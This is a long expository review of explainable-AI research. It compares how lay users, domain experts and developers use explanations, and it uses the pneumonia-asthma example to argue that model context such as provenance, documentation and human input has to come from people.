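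The hospital could instead write, "Compared with our average patient, your asthma roughly halves the odds of death that the model predicts." This solves the problem of scale and names the baseline. But the sentence sounds like a medical fact, so patients are more likely to mistake correlation for causation. A patient who would have ignored the −0.63 might now worry less about his asthma.

The patient probably wants to know why the hospital is sending him home and what he should do next. None of the three SHAP values helps with that. He can't change his age or his asthma, and his blood pressure is already normal. Training in statistics wouldn't solve this problem. *Better Together?* (2024), which regards LIME and SHAP as tools for experts, also reports that people new to AI want to know what a system is for and who is responsible for it, and SHAP values don't include this information.

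### A model that anyone can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether lay users benefit from seeing a model's weights when its variables are familiar. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly with the help of a linear model, which computes a weighted sum like the score in the pneumonia formula.

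In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups saw the model's weights and its predictions, two saw only the predictions, and one had no model. In each pair, one group had a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and the other had a model with eight. The two models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed almost only in what they saw of the model. After practicing, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

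People who saw the weights of a two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so lay users can read a simple model. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In both experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

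Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Ignorance of apartments doesn't explain the result, since people without a model made better estimates than people with one for the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note that pointed out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

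All the participants were laypeople, so developers might have made the same mistake. But the note worked without teaching anyone about linear models, which suggests that the mistake came more from the presentation than from what people knew.

### People with and without AI training

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots made the same moves, but one gave reasons for them in words, one only described them, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, learned estimates of how useful each possible action is in the current situation. They determined the robot's moves, because it always chose the action with the highest value.

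Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and the people with AI training were more inclined to do so. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier account of the same study, the researchers had not expected unlabelled numbers to raise trust in either group.

This result casts some doubt on the third premise. If lack of training were the main problem, the trained group should have been more careful with unexplained numbers. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that data scientists misread tools made for them. However, the robot study measured impressions, such as how intelligent the robot seemed, and didn't test which group would be better at finding a fault. The trained participants also hadn't built the robot, and its developer would at least have known what the numbers stood for.

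People's training seems to affect how they interpret a number. Ehsan and colleagues describe earlier research in which business analysts read a model's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists considered which types of error contributed to it.

In *Show Me How* (2025), a chat program explained counterfactuals to novices and to better-informed users. The informed users rated the explanations about 11% more understandable, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Trust was only 3% higher among the novices. Some of the informed users were wary because they knew that chatbots can give plausible but wrong answers, whereas knowledge of AI apparently made people less cautious about a robot that displayed numbers.

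### Showing examples instead of numbers

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 native English speakers to judge whether a network had correctly recognized digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. For each digit, participants saw the image and three training examples of the digit the network had predicted. The network was wrong about half of the 36 images.

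One group saw the examples most similar to the image by the network's own internal measure. The other group saw examples that were typical of the predicted digit in the parts of an image that matter for that digit, which were found using LIME and a related global method. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 6, the first method may find unusual sixes that resemble the 4, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Typical sixes make the mismatch easier to see.

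The group with typical examples correctly judged 70% of the predictions, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. The improvement was mainly in judging the network's mistakes, and the participants were just as confident in its correct predictions. They didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

The gain is modest, and the study can't show how people would have done without examples, because everyone saw some. But it shows how a developer's tool can help people who never see its output. LIME helped choose the pictures, and the participants only had to compare shapes. A developer might prefer the other set of examples, since an unusual 6 that looks like a 4 could help her work out why the network made the mistake.

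### When lay users found the fault

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the Space Invaders study by Olson and colleagues, in which the share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%, according to Rachum and colleagues. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes the task, in which participants had to say which of two programs was flawed. The programs had almost the same average score, and people couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so 57% was hardly better than chance.

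The explanations were counterfactual states (altered scenes), with the changes highlighted in colour. The researchers produced them by searching through the program's activations, so the method is as model-specific as many that developers use. But the participants only had to look at a picture of a game. Since the flawed program couldn't detect its own ship, they could look for a program that seemed not to respond to the ship.

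The researchers chose this flaw because others they tried were too easy to spot without help. For example, a program that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half. They also changed a setting for the flawed program so that its altered pictures would differ visibly from the originals. Lay users might do much worse with a less suitable explanation, but the result still shows that some people without AI training can use explanations to find faults.

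In an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson, non-experts found larger decision trees more understandable, which contradicts the idea that lay users always need a shorter explanation. This is weaker evidence, however, because people can find a model understandable without being able to use it well. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights were more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but they followed it no more closely.

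### Explanations and the quality of decisions

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed four data sets covering 16 kinds of test, in which 1,423 people made 50,390 decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation of it. It mainly compared this approach with combining independent judgements by people and the AI, which was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It isn't a meta-analysis of all the research on explanations. One data set came from expert dermatologists. For them, combining independent judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, but advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone, so their medical expertise evidently didn't make the explanations useful.

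The independent procedure did worse only on fake hotel reviews, where people judging alone were right 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute. Explanations can help with this kind of task, as they did in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In another study they reanalysed, people judged the sentiment of a text, and explanations hardly helped because they contained little that people weren't already using. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, then choosing an explanation that supplies what they missed. A designer who did this would need to know what people get wrong in the task, however much or little those people know about AI.

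### The domain expert without AI training

A doctor may need help understanding the scale of the −0.63 for asthma, but she is better able than most developers to see that its sign is suspicious. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a consistent finding from Wang and Yin, who studied people predicting whether offenders would reoffend. When users knew something about the task, attributions worked better than other explanations. They improved users' understanding, their awareness of uncertainty and the match between their trust and the model's reliability. The dermatologists' results show that knowledgeable users don't always get these benefits.

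According to Theis and colleagues, domain experts want explanations in the terms of their profession. A doctor might want to know how relevant a result is to different groups of patients, or whether other doctors consider it valid, but could not learn either from the formula's weights.

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, found more agreement between experts and developers. They studied a model that suggests how much a car manufacturer should contribute to a customer's repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. (BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors.) They asked 23 people to choose among four ways of presenting an explanation. Eleven used the model's suggestions in their work, six built the model, and six, such as managers and business specialists, examined it critically.

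The 11 users, and all 23 people taken together, had a statistically significant preference for a text based on SHAP values, which ranked the features instead of giving their sizes. The paper doesn't report a significant preference among the builders or the managers and specialists alone. All three groups tended to agree that the explanations increased their trust. The researchers based this partly on a test that found no difference between the groups, but such a test can easily miss a difference between groups of 11, six and six. They didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

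The three groups also didn't include customers. Haas and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to be less useful to the company's assessors than to car dealers and customers, who could learn from them how to change a request to get more money. The same text could be equally clear to an assessor and a customer but give only the assessor the information he needed.

In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) tried to fit explanations to people's questions automatically. Previous research and their own contact with clinicians suggested that users prefer explanations tailored to their questions. Their program takes a question about a diabetes prediction, selects a method such as SHAP and has a language model write up the result. Over 90% of the 20 participants said that it helped them trust the AI, but the participants were students and researchers who worked with AI.

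The written explanations scored 25% for faithfulness, which here means agreement with the data given to the language model. The 70% figure in the abstract is for the feature scores before the language model wrote about them. A more readable presentation can therefore be less accurate, and a lay user would have difficulty noticing.

### The software engineer who only uses an AI tool

A software engineer who uses an AI tool to check code has technical training but doesn't build or repair the model. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 34 people with programming experience, about half of them professional software developers. The participants decided whether to accept each of nine changes to Python programs, with recommendations from the language model GPT-4o.

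| What participants saw | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and notes on particular lines of code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust was highest with the fullest explanation, but people agreed with the AI most often when they saw only its reasons. Each of these results was statistically clear only in comparison with giving no explanation. A mistake in the random assignment also made some code changes appear too often in certain conditions.

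The AI's recommendation always matched the real project's decision, so agreeing with it was the same as being right. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch a bad recommendation. But every comment that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from someone who had seen the fullest explanation. These participants' expertise let them dispute its details, which might have been valuable if the AI had been wrong.

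Gao and colleagues considered SHAP and LIME but rejected them, partly because their output would be difficult to interpret in code review. Although the participants had technical training, they judged changes as users would, mostly by qualities of the code, such as whether it was readable and correct.

### Where the divide lies

None of these experiments gave developers and lay users the same task, with and without the same explanation, and compared how much each group improved. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much less an explanation helps lay users than developers.

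Expertise seems to matter less than the argument requires. When shown suitable pictures, non-experts caught a network's mistakes and identified a flawed program, both of which are developers' tasks. Expertise matters more for deciding whether a pattern in the data reflects a cause, but for the pneumonia model this takes medical knowledge as much as knowledge of AI.

The best experimental evidence is that presentation matters, because researchers changed what people saw while keeping the model's predictions the same. Better presentation could probably prevent many of the failures described here, but it can't help when the explanation doesn't contain the answer. The difference in what people are asking is therefore more basic. The software engineer and the patient know very different things, but both are asking about a particular case, while the developer is asking about the model.

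Lay users may also ask the kinds of questions developers ask. A patient who wants to challenge a prediction about him may ask how often the model is wrong about people with asthma. He would then need some of the same statistics as a developer, though probably with more help reading them.

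## Context that must come from people

A patient asking why the hospital is sending him home and a developer asking why the asthma parameter is negative may both need facts that the model doesn't contain. Some concern the *use case*: who acts on the output, what they do with it and what the consequences of a mistake are. Others concern the *development process*: where the data came from, what was discarded and why the developers chose one design over another.

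*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes the use case by the audience for the explanation, the operating conditions, the harm the system could do and the law that applies. It gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. An engineer who investigates the failure needs a detailed record of the car's decisions. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognized the cyclist, so she can brake.

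Even with the simple pneumonia formula, the decision to admit a patient depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the hospital believes that sending home a patient who then dies is 9 times as bad as admitting a patient who would have survived at home, and that admission would have saved the first patient. For a predicted risk *p*, admission is the better choice when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when the risk is above 10%. If the hospital considers the first mistake 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and the 70-year-old with asthma, whose predicted risk is 6.3%, is admitted instead of being sent home. The formula is the same in both cases, so people have to judge whether 9 or 19 is right and can't find the answer by inspecting the parameters.

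### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The invented weight of −0.7 imitates a pattern from a real project. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

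According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes how the team found the reason by asking the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought about it and said the pattern was probably true. They suggested that one cause was intensive treatment and another was that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and get to a doctor sooner.

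This explanation is only probable, although the 2015 paper presents it as a fact. None of the 46 inputs listed in the paper records what treatment a patient received or how soon, so the pneumonia data could not test the doctors' informed opinion. A hospital's admission records might also have shown how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so clinicians may not have been the only possible source of this information. But someone would have needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to think of checking those records.

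The team decided not to use its neural networks on patients, although they were the most accurate models. On one set of data, a network gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, the type of model that the pneumonia formula represents. The team knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but worried about similar patterns that it had not noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

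Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model with a few joint terms on the records of 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. (The 2017 account names chest pain and heart disease instead.) A developer could see these patterns by reading the curves, but would still have to ask doctors whether to remove them.

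### Repairing the weight

The developer could change the asthma weight in the pneumonia formula in a few seconds, but choosing the new number is difficult. Changing it from −0.7 to 0 raises the predicted risk for our 70-year-old from 6.3% to 11.9%, and changing it to +0.7 raises the risk to 21.4%. The doctors believed that asthma patients were in much greater danger without hospital treatment, but the records didn't show how much greater, because these patients had received that treatment. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change people's care just to collect better data.

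Caruana recommends keeping inputs like asthma in the data, training a readable model and then editing it. The 2015 paper mentions deleting the asthma column and retraining as a possible repair for the neural networks, but Caruana later wrote that removing such columns can't solve the problem, probably because other inputs overlap with asthma. For example, the hospital data also included wheezing, and a model retrained without the asthma column could give wheezing a negative weight.

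Whether the weight needs repairing depends on how the model will be used. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients' future care. Asthma patients will go on receiving good treatment, so the negative weight makes the company's forecasts more accurate. The same weight is dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to treat. He concludes that a model is right or wrong only for a particular purpose.

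### Two identical models with different histories

The insurer and the hospital use one model for different purposes. Two models can also be identical but have different histories.

Suppose hospital A treated 100 pneumonia patients with asthma, gave all of them intensive care, and 6 died. Hospital B treated 112 such patients in an ordinary ward, and 18 died. B had transferred 12 of those 18 to a larger hospital shortly before they died, and its export program left out all transferred patients. B's file therefore also contains 100 patients with asthma and 6 deaths. If all the other records match too, and both hospitals use the same training procedure from the same starting values, their models will have the same parameters, including an asthma weight of −0.7.

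Hospital A's records are complete, but its developer has to account for the intensive care. Hospital B's developer has to find the 12 missing patients and retrain the model.

She can't find out which repair she needs from any method that examines only the model. If everything that goes into an explanation method is the same for A and B, the result must be the same too. This is true of SHAP, sparse autoencoders and any future method. A method that uses random sampling may give slightly different results on each run, but the differences won't depend on which hospital the model came from.

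This argument is about exact copies. Real models with different histories usually differ somewhere, and those differences can be clues to their histories. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues noticed that the curve for heart rate had a strange shape. They checked and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently somebody had entered 0 for every heart rate that was normal or unmeasured. The researchers could not have worked this out from the curve alone; they also needed the data and some medical common sense. If a doctor later entered a normal heart rate of 80, the model would be making a prediction from a value that was absent from its training data.

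### Would the training data or project documents be enough?

*Data-attribution* methods estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction or a parameter. They need the training data as well as the model, so they can distinguish some models whose internals look identical. In the earlier training example, the death of the 70-year-old with asthma raised the asthma weight by about 0.009. If he had survived, the same step would have lowered it by about 0.0006. A developer who saw these figures would know that the negative weight comes from a large number of survivors.

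She still would not know why they survived. Hospitals A and B have identical files, so data attribution gives the same scores for both. It can't score the 12 patients missing from B's file or reveal treatment that nobody recorded.

A language model is more likely to find the missing context if it can read the project's documents. If hospital A has a written rule that asthma patients go to intensive care, or hospital B's export program has a line of code that drops transferred patients, a language model might find it faster than a person would. A person therefore doesn't always have to supply the context, though the knowledge still came from the people who wrote the rule and the code. If the nurses at hospital A send asthma patients to intensive care out of habit and nobody has written this down, the language model can't learn it from the documents.

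The asthma story is famous in machine learning and probably appears in language models' training data. If a developer asks a language model why hospital B's model has a negative weight for asthma, the language model might well answer that asthma patients receive intensive care, which is plausible but false for this hospital. The developer should ask for the document that supports the answer, and treat an answer without one as a guess to check with the staff.

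### Recording where a model came from

*Provenance* records are meant to preserve a model's history while people still remember it. In *Don't Forget Your Roots!*, Jentzsch and Hochgeschwender (2019) argue that explaining a model accurately requires knowing the design decisions and other information from its development. They criticize post hoc methods for considering only the finished system, and propose borrowing the methods software engineers use to track where programs come from. They don't test whether such records help anyone, and the paper's conference summary mentions only initial steps towards putting the idea into practice.

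*Provenance documentation to enable explainable and trustworthy AI* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reviews this field and describes provenance as a record of who did what, when and where at each step. The records link *entities*, such as a file, to *activities*, such as cleaning the file, and to *agents*, the people or programs responsible. For hospital B, an entry might record that the export program (agent) produced version 3 of the patient file (entity) on 4 March by removing 12 transferred patients (activity).

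That entry would have solved hospital B's problem. It might also have helped the lead data scientist interviewed by Hong and colleagues, whose colleague had told him to use the parameters "from last time". But the four questions don't include "why". A program can automatically log that 12 patients disappeared from the file, but whoever decided to drop transferred patients has to write down the reason.

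Records also tend to stop at an organization's boundary. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, write that people usually lose sight of data once it moves to another piece of software or another organization. A faulty sensor in one system can then cause errors in several others that are hard to trace back. Singh and colleagues therefore want provenance records to cover every system that contributes to a decision or acts on it. For the hospital, this would mean recording which laboratory measured a patient's blood values and what the bed-management software did with the prediction.

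Context from people can also help organizations comply with the law. Under EU data protection law, an organization may use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose they were collected for. A hospital that receives records from another organization can't comply if it doesn't know that purpose.

### Datasheets, model cards and the AI Act

Provenance logs are easier for computers to use than for people. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, a document in which the creators of a data set describe it for other people. It covers topics such as why they made the data set, how they collected and cleaned the data, what is missing and which uses they advise against. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a similar document about a trained model. Theis and colleagues describe it as a non-technical way to give practitioners details of a model's training,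 evaluation and intended use.

A good model card for the pneumonia formula would state that the model predicts deaths among patients who receive the hospital's usual treatment, and that nobody should use it to decide who gets that treatment. This statement would prevent the most dangerous mistake, but a developer can't derive it from the four parameters.

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this documentation compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex IV requires the provider, the organization that develops the system or has it developed, to include in the technical documentation the system's intended purpose, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Article 13 requires the instructions for *deployers*, the organizations that use the system, to describe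 its intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could lead to risks, and the arrangements for human oversight.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

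Under Annex IV, providers must record what they did and why, which is more than a typical provenance log covers. But a form only collects answers to the questions on it. A provider could truthfully describe the source, selection and cleaning of the pneumonia data without mentioning intensive care, because nobody had yet thought to ask about asthma.

Written accounts can also be wrong. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez retell the asthma story and say the model predicted whether patients would return to hospital, when it actually predicted whether they would die. They may have confused two studies in the paper by Caruana and colleagues, one on pneumonia and one on readmission. A developer who relied on their retelling would misunderstand what the model's output meant.

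This table separates what the pneumonia developer could look up, if someone had kept good records, from what she would still have to ask people.

| The developer's question | What a record could contain | What she has to ask people |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients are missing from the data? | A log of every removed row | Whether some patients never got into the system |
| What does a heart rate of 0 mean? | The coding rules | What staff actually typed when they were busy |
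| Why is the asthma weight negative? | Admissions to intensive care | Whether intensive care is a plausible explanation |
| Why an additive model and not a network? | The design decision and its stated reasons | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Where should the threshold be? | The threshold in use | How bad each kind of mistake is |

An answer can move from the right-hand column to the middle one as soon as someone writes it down. For the last row, the hospital can record how bad it considers each mistake, but it may have to reconsider when the number of free beds or the available treatments change.

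### People in the loop

Human-in-the-loop methods don't depend on what someone has already written down. Theis and colleagues sort them by the stage at which people take part.

At the data stage, people label examples, often a small selection that represents the rest. During training, they give feedback on a model's decisions or demonstrate what to do for it to imitate. One air traffic management project combined controllers' solutions to conflicts between aircraft with solutions that a program had learned by trial and error. The aim was to make controllers more willing to accept the result. During use, people accept or reject the system's suggestions, choose between several, or ask for an explanation.

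*Talking Back* (2025) describes some less common forms of input. After an expert labels a case, a system may show a counterfactual, such as a slightly altered version of the case, for the expert to decide whether the label still applies. A person and a program may build a decision tree together. In a system called FRANK, the user can reject or change the system's explanations.

Just before a model goes into use, people can help decide when to trust it. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers act as moderators who wanted to use a model that detects abusive comments. The workers searched for keywords, looked at the model's decisions on comments that contained them, and chose the keywords for which they trusted the model. The model would then flag only comments that contained a chosen keyword and that it classified as abusive.

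This procedure made flags more reliable than the model alone, whether the model had been trained on similar or different comments. It improved on the keywords alone only when the training comments were similar. So the workers could tell to some extent where a model was reliable, but they could not make up for one that was poorly suited to the comments. Explanations helped them find good rules more efficiently.

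Lai and colleagues had earlier tried a version of their model in a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much time the moderators have and what their community tolerates, and the researchers learned that limit only from the moderators.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

*Explanatory interactive learning* uses explanations to collect this knowledge and put it into the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop. In a *debugging session*, the program selects some cases and shows a person its prediction and an explanation for each, such as the part of an X-ray that influenced it most. The person marks anything the model should not be using. In the *update step*, the program retrains the model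 with these corrections before the next session begins.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, provided a widely used way to do the update. They add a penalty to the loss function for relying on the inputs that a person has marked:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

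The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. Here *n* is a case, *k* is a possible outcome, *y* is 1 for the actual outcome and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ* is the predicted probability. In the middle part, *A*<sub>*nd*</sub> is 1 if the person has marked input *d* as irrelevant in case *n* and 0 otherwise. The expression next to it is the gradient for that input. The last part is a common penalty on large parameters *θ*.

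Suppose a doctor marks asthma as irrelevant for the 70-year-old, who survived. With asthma's weight at −0.7, the ordinary penalty is 0.07. The gradient for asthma is about −0.61, so if λ<sub>1</sub> is 1, the gradient penalty is its square, 0.37. Leaving out the last part of the loss, the total is 0.44. With a weight of −0.1, the ordinary penalty rises to 0.12 because the predicted risk is higher, but the gradient penalty almost disappears, and the loss falls to 0.12. Training therefore moves the weight towards zero, even though the model then fits this patient's record less well.

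The gradient penalty won't move the weight on asthma past zero, because it squares the gradient and so treats reliance on asthma as equally bad in either direction. The doctor believes that asthma is dangerous for a patient at home, but she can only mark it as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize large gradients on irrelevant inputs, and not small gradients on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a gradient should be. Their method is well suited to a copyright mark on a picture of a horse, which should have no effect on the prediction. For asthma, a readable model that the doctor can edit directly is a better choice.

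Ross and colleagues also chose a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs, because people's marks may be imprecise. With a soft penalty, a model can still use a marked input if the data support it strongly enough.

### What the experiments found

To test whether the penalty could change which rule a model uses, Ross and colleagues made five-by-five-pixel images that a network could classify equally well by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned to use the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned to use the top row instead.

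This required marking about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough. At one minute per picture, that cuts the work from about 17 hours to less than one.

In another test, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on ordinary digits got 96% of the test pictures right. The network trained with the squares got 99.6% of its training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the shade. They report that LIME and gradients both exposed the problem and the penalty overcame it.

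Teso and Kersting (2019) showed users explanations from LIME and turned their corrections into additional training examples. In the pneumonia case, if a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the program would add copies of the patient's record with asthma switched on or off at random and the outcome unchanged. This weakens the link between asthma and survival in the data. Because the method works by changing the training data, it can be used with any type of model, including one whose gradients can't be calculated. They tested the idea on pictures with planted decoys, much as Ross and colleagues had.

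Schramowski and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves but had been relying on parts of the image outside the leaf. Pesenti and colleagues cite this as a case in which subject-matter experts removed a misleading pattern from a model. They also mention an earlier system that helped laypeople adapt a spam filter to their needs.

These experiments concern what happens after a person gives the right correction, whereas Pesenti and colleagues studied how good people's corrections are. They showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a program had found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The program didn't exist, so the researchers could control exactly how often the boxes were wrong.

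The researchers measured how much of the face the participant's final box covered. The table shows the averages, where 1 means the whole face. The figures for the second experiment come from its second session, after participants had heard that the program had been learning from everyone's corrections.

| | First experiment (359 people) | Second experiment (354 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pictures | 0.88 | 0.89 |
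| Hard pictures | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Original box correct | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Original box wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Earlier research had suggested that people become too suspicious of a system if they see it fail at the start, and too trusting if they see it succeed. Pesenti and colleagues found only small effects of this kind. In the first experiment, people who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to accept a wrong box on a hard picture. In the second, the quality of the program in the first session hardly affected how people treated it after the supposed update.

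The authors describe the corrections as generally satisfactory, but the results for hard pictures are less reassuring. In the first experiment, when the original box covered the face perfectly, the final box covered only 67% of it on average, because some people moved a correct box away. Using such corrections in a penalty would teach a model to ignore what it should be looking at. The researchers didn't retrain a model, so we don't know how much damage this would do. Judging whether asthma should matter also requires expertise that finding a face does not.

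### Cost, error and disagreement

An expert's time limits how much of a model anyone can check. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of the 56 terms in the additive model for pneumonia would need less than five hours. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, which would take about 370 hours to review at the same rate. They examined only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. This makes the model easier to follow but leaves most of its terms unchecked for problems like the asthma one.

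Ross and colleagues propose a way to use less of an expert's time. Their program trains a model, marks the inputs it relied on most, and trains another model that must avoid them. After a few rounds, an expert can compare several accurate models and pick the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. In the test with the coloured corners, the second model learned the other rule without anyone marking inputs by hand. The expert still has to choose, because all the candidates fit the data.

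Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost that explanations can involve, such as the expense of keeping logs of decisions. They consider an explanation worthwhile to society only when its benefits exceed its costs. A decision about whom to admit to hospital justifies a meeting with doctors, but a film recommendation probably doesn't justify a similar effort.

Experts also make mistakes, and there is some theory on how their mistakes affect a learner. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) studies a learner that receives corrections naming distinguishing features, such as "this one has stripes and that one doesn't". It cites Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), who designed a learner for teachers who sometimes break the rules of this exchange. They proved a limit on the learner's mistakes that depends on how many times the teacher breaks the rules. To apply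 this result, a developer would need to know how often her experts are wrong, which the theory can't provide.

When experts disagree, it helps to find out what they disagree about. Suppose one doctor wants to leave the asthma weight at −0.7, another wants 0 and a third wants +0.7. Averaging the three gives 0, as if everyone had agreed that asthma doesn't matter. But the first doctor may be thinking of patients who will receive intensive care, and the third of patients at home. These two could agree about medicine but have different uses for the model in mind.

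### Does context require a human in the loop?

Theis and colleagues claim in a single sentence that context requires at least human-in-the-loop methods, and they don't test the claim. Their statement that common explanation methods rarely address context has more support. Emamirad, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, compared 15 earlier surveys of the field and found only two that considered users' needs, their knowledge and the setting in which they use a system.

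The claim is true if it means that people have to supply the information at some point. The example of the two hospitals shows this, because nothing in the model or even the training data distinguishes them. But the claim is too strong if it refers to human-in-the-loop methods as Theis and colleagues define them, as ways for people to oversee and interact with a system at various stages of its life. Hospital A could write down its rule about intensive care once, and a developer could read it years later without anyone interacting with the model.

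Human-in-the-loop methods may also fail to give the developer the information she wants. Theis and colleagues note that these methods are mainly meant to improve the model, and that researchers have paid less attention to explanations that serve the user. Explanatory interactive learning moves a doctor's knowledge into the parameters but doesn't necessarily pass it on to another person.

Suppose the doctor and the developer set the asthma weight to 0 and later leave the hospital without writing a note about the change. The next developer can't tell from the weight whether the data showed no effect or somebody removed one. If she retrains the model on the old records, the weight will go back to −0.7.
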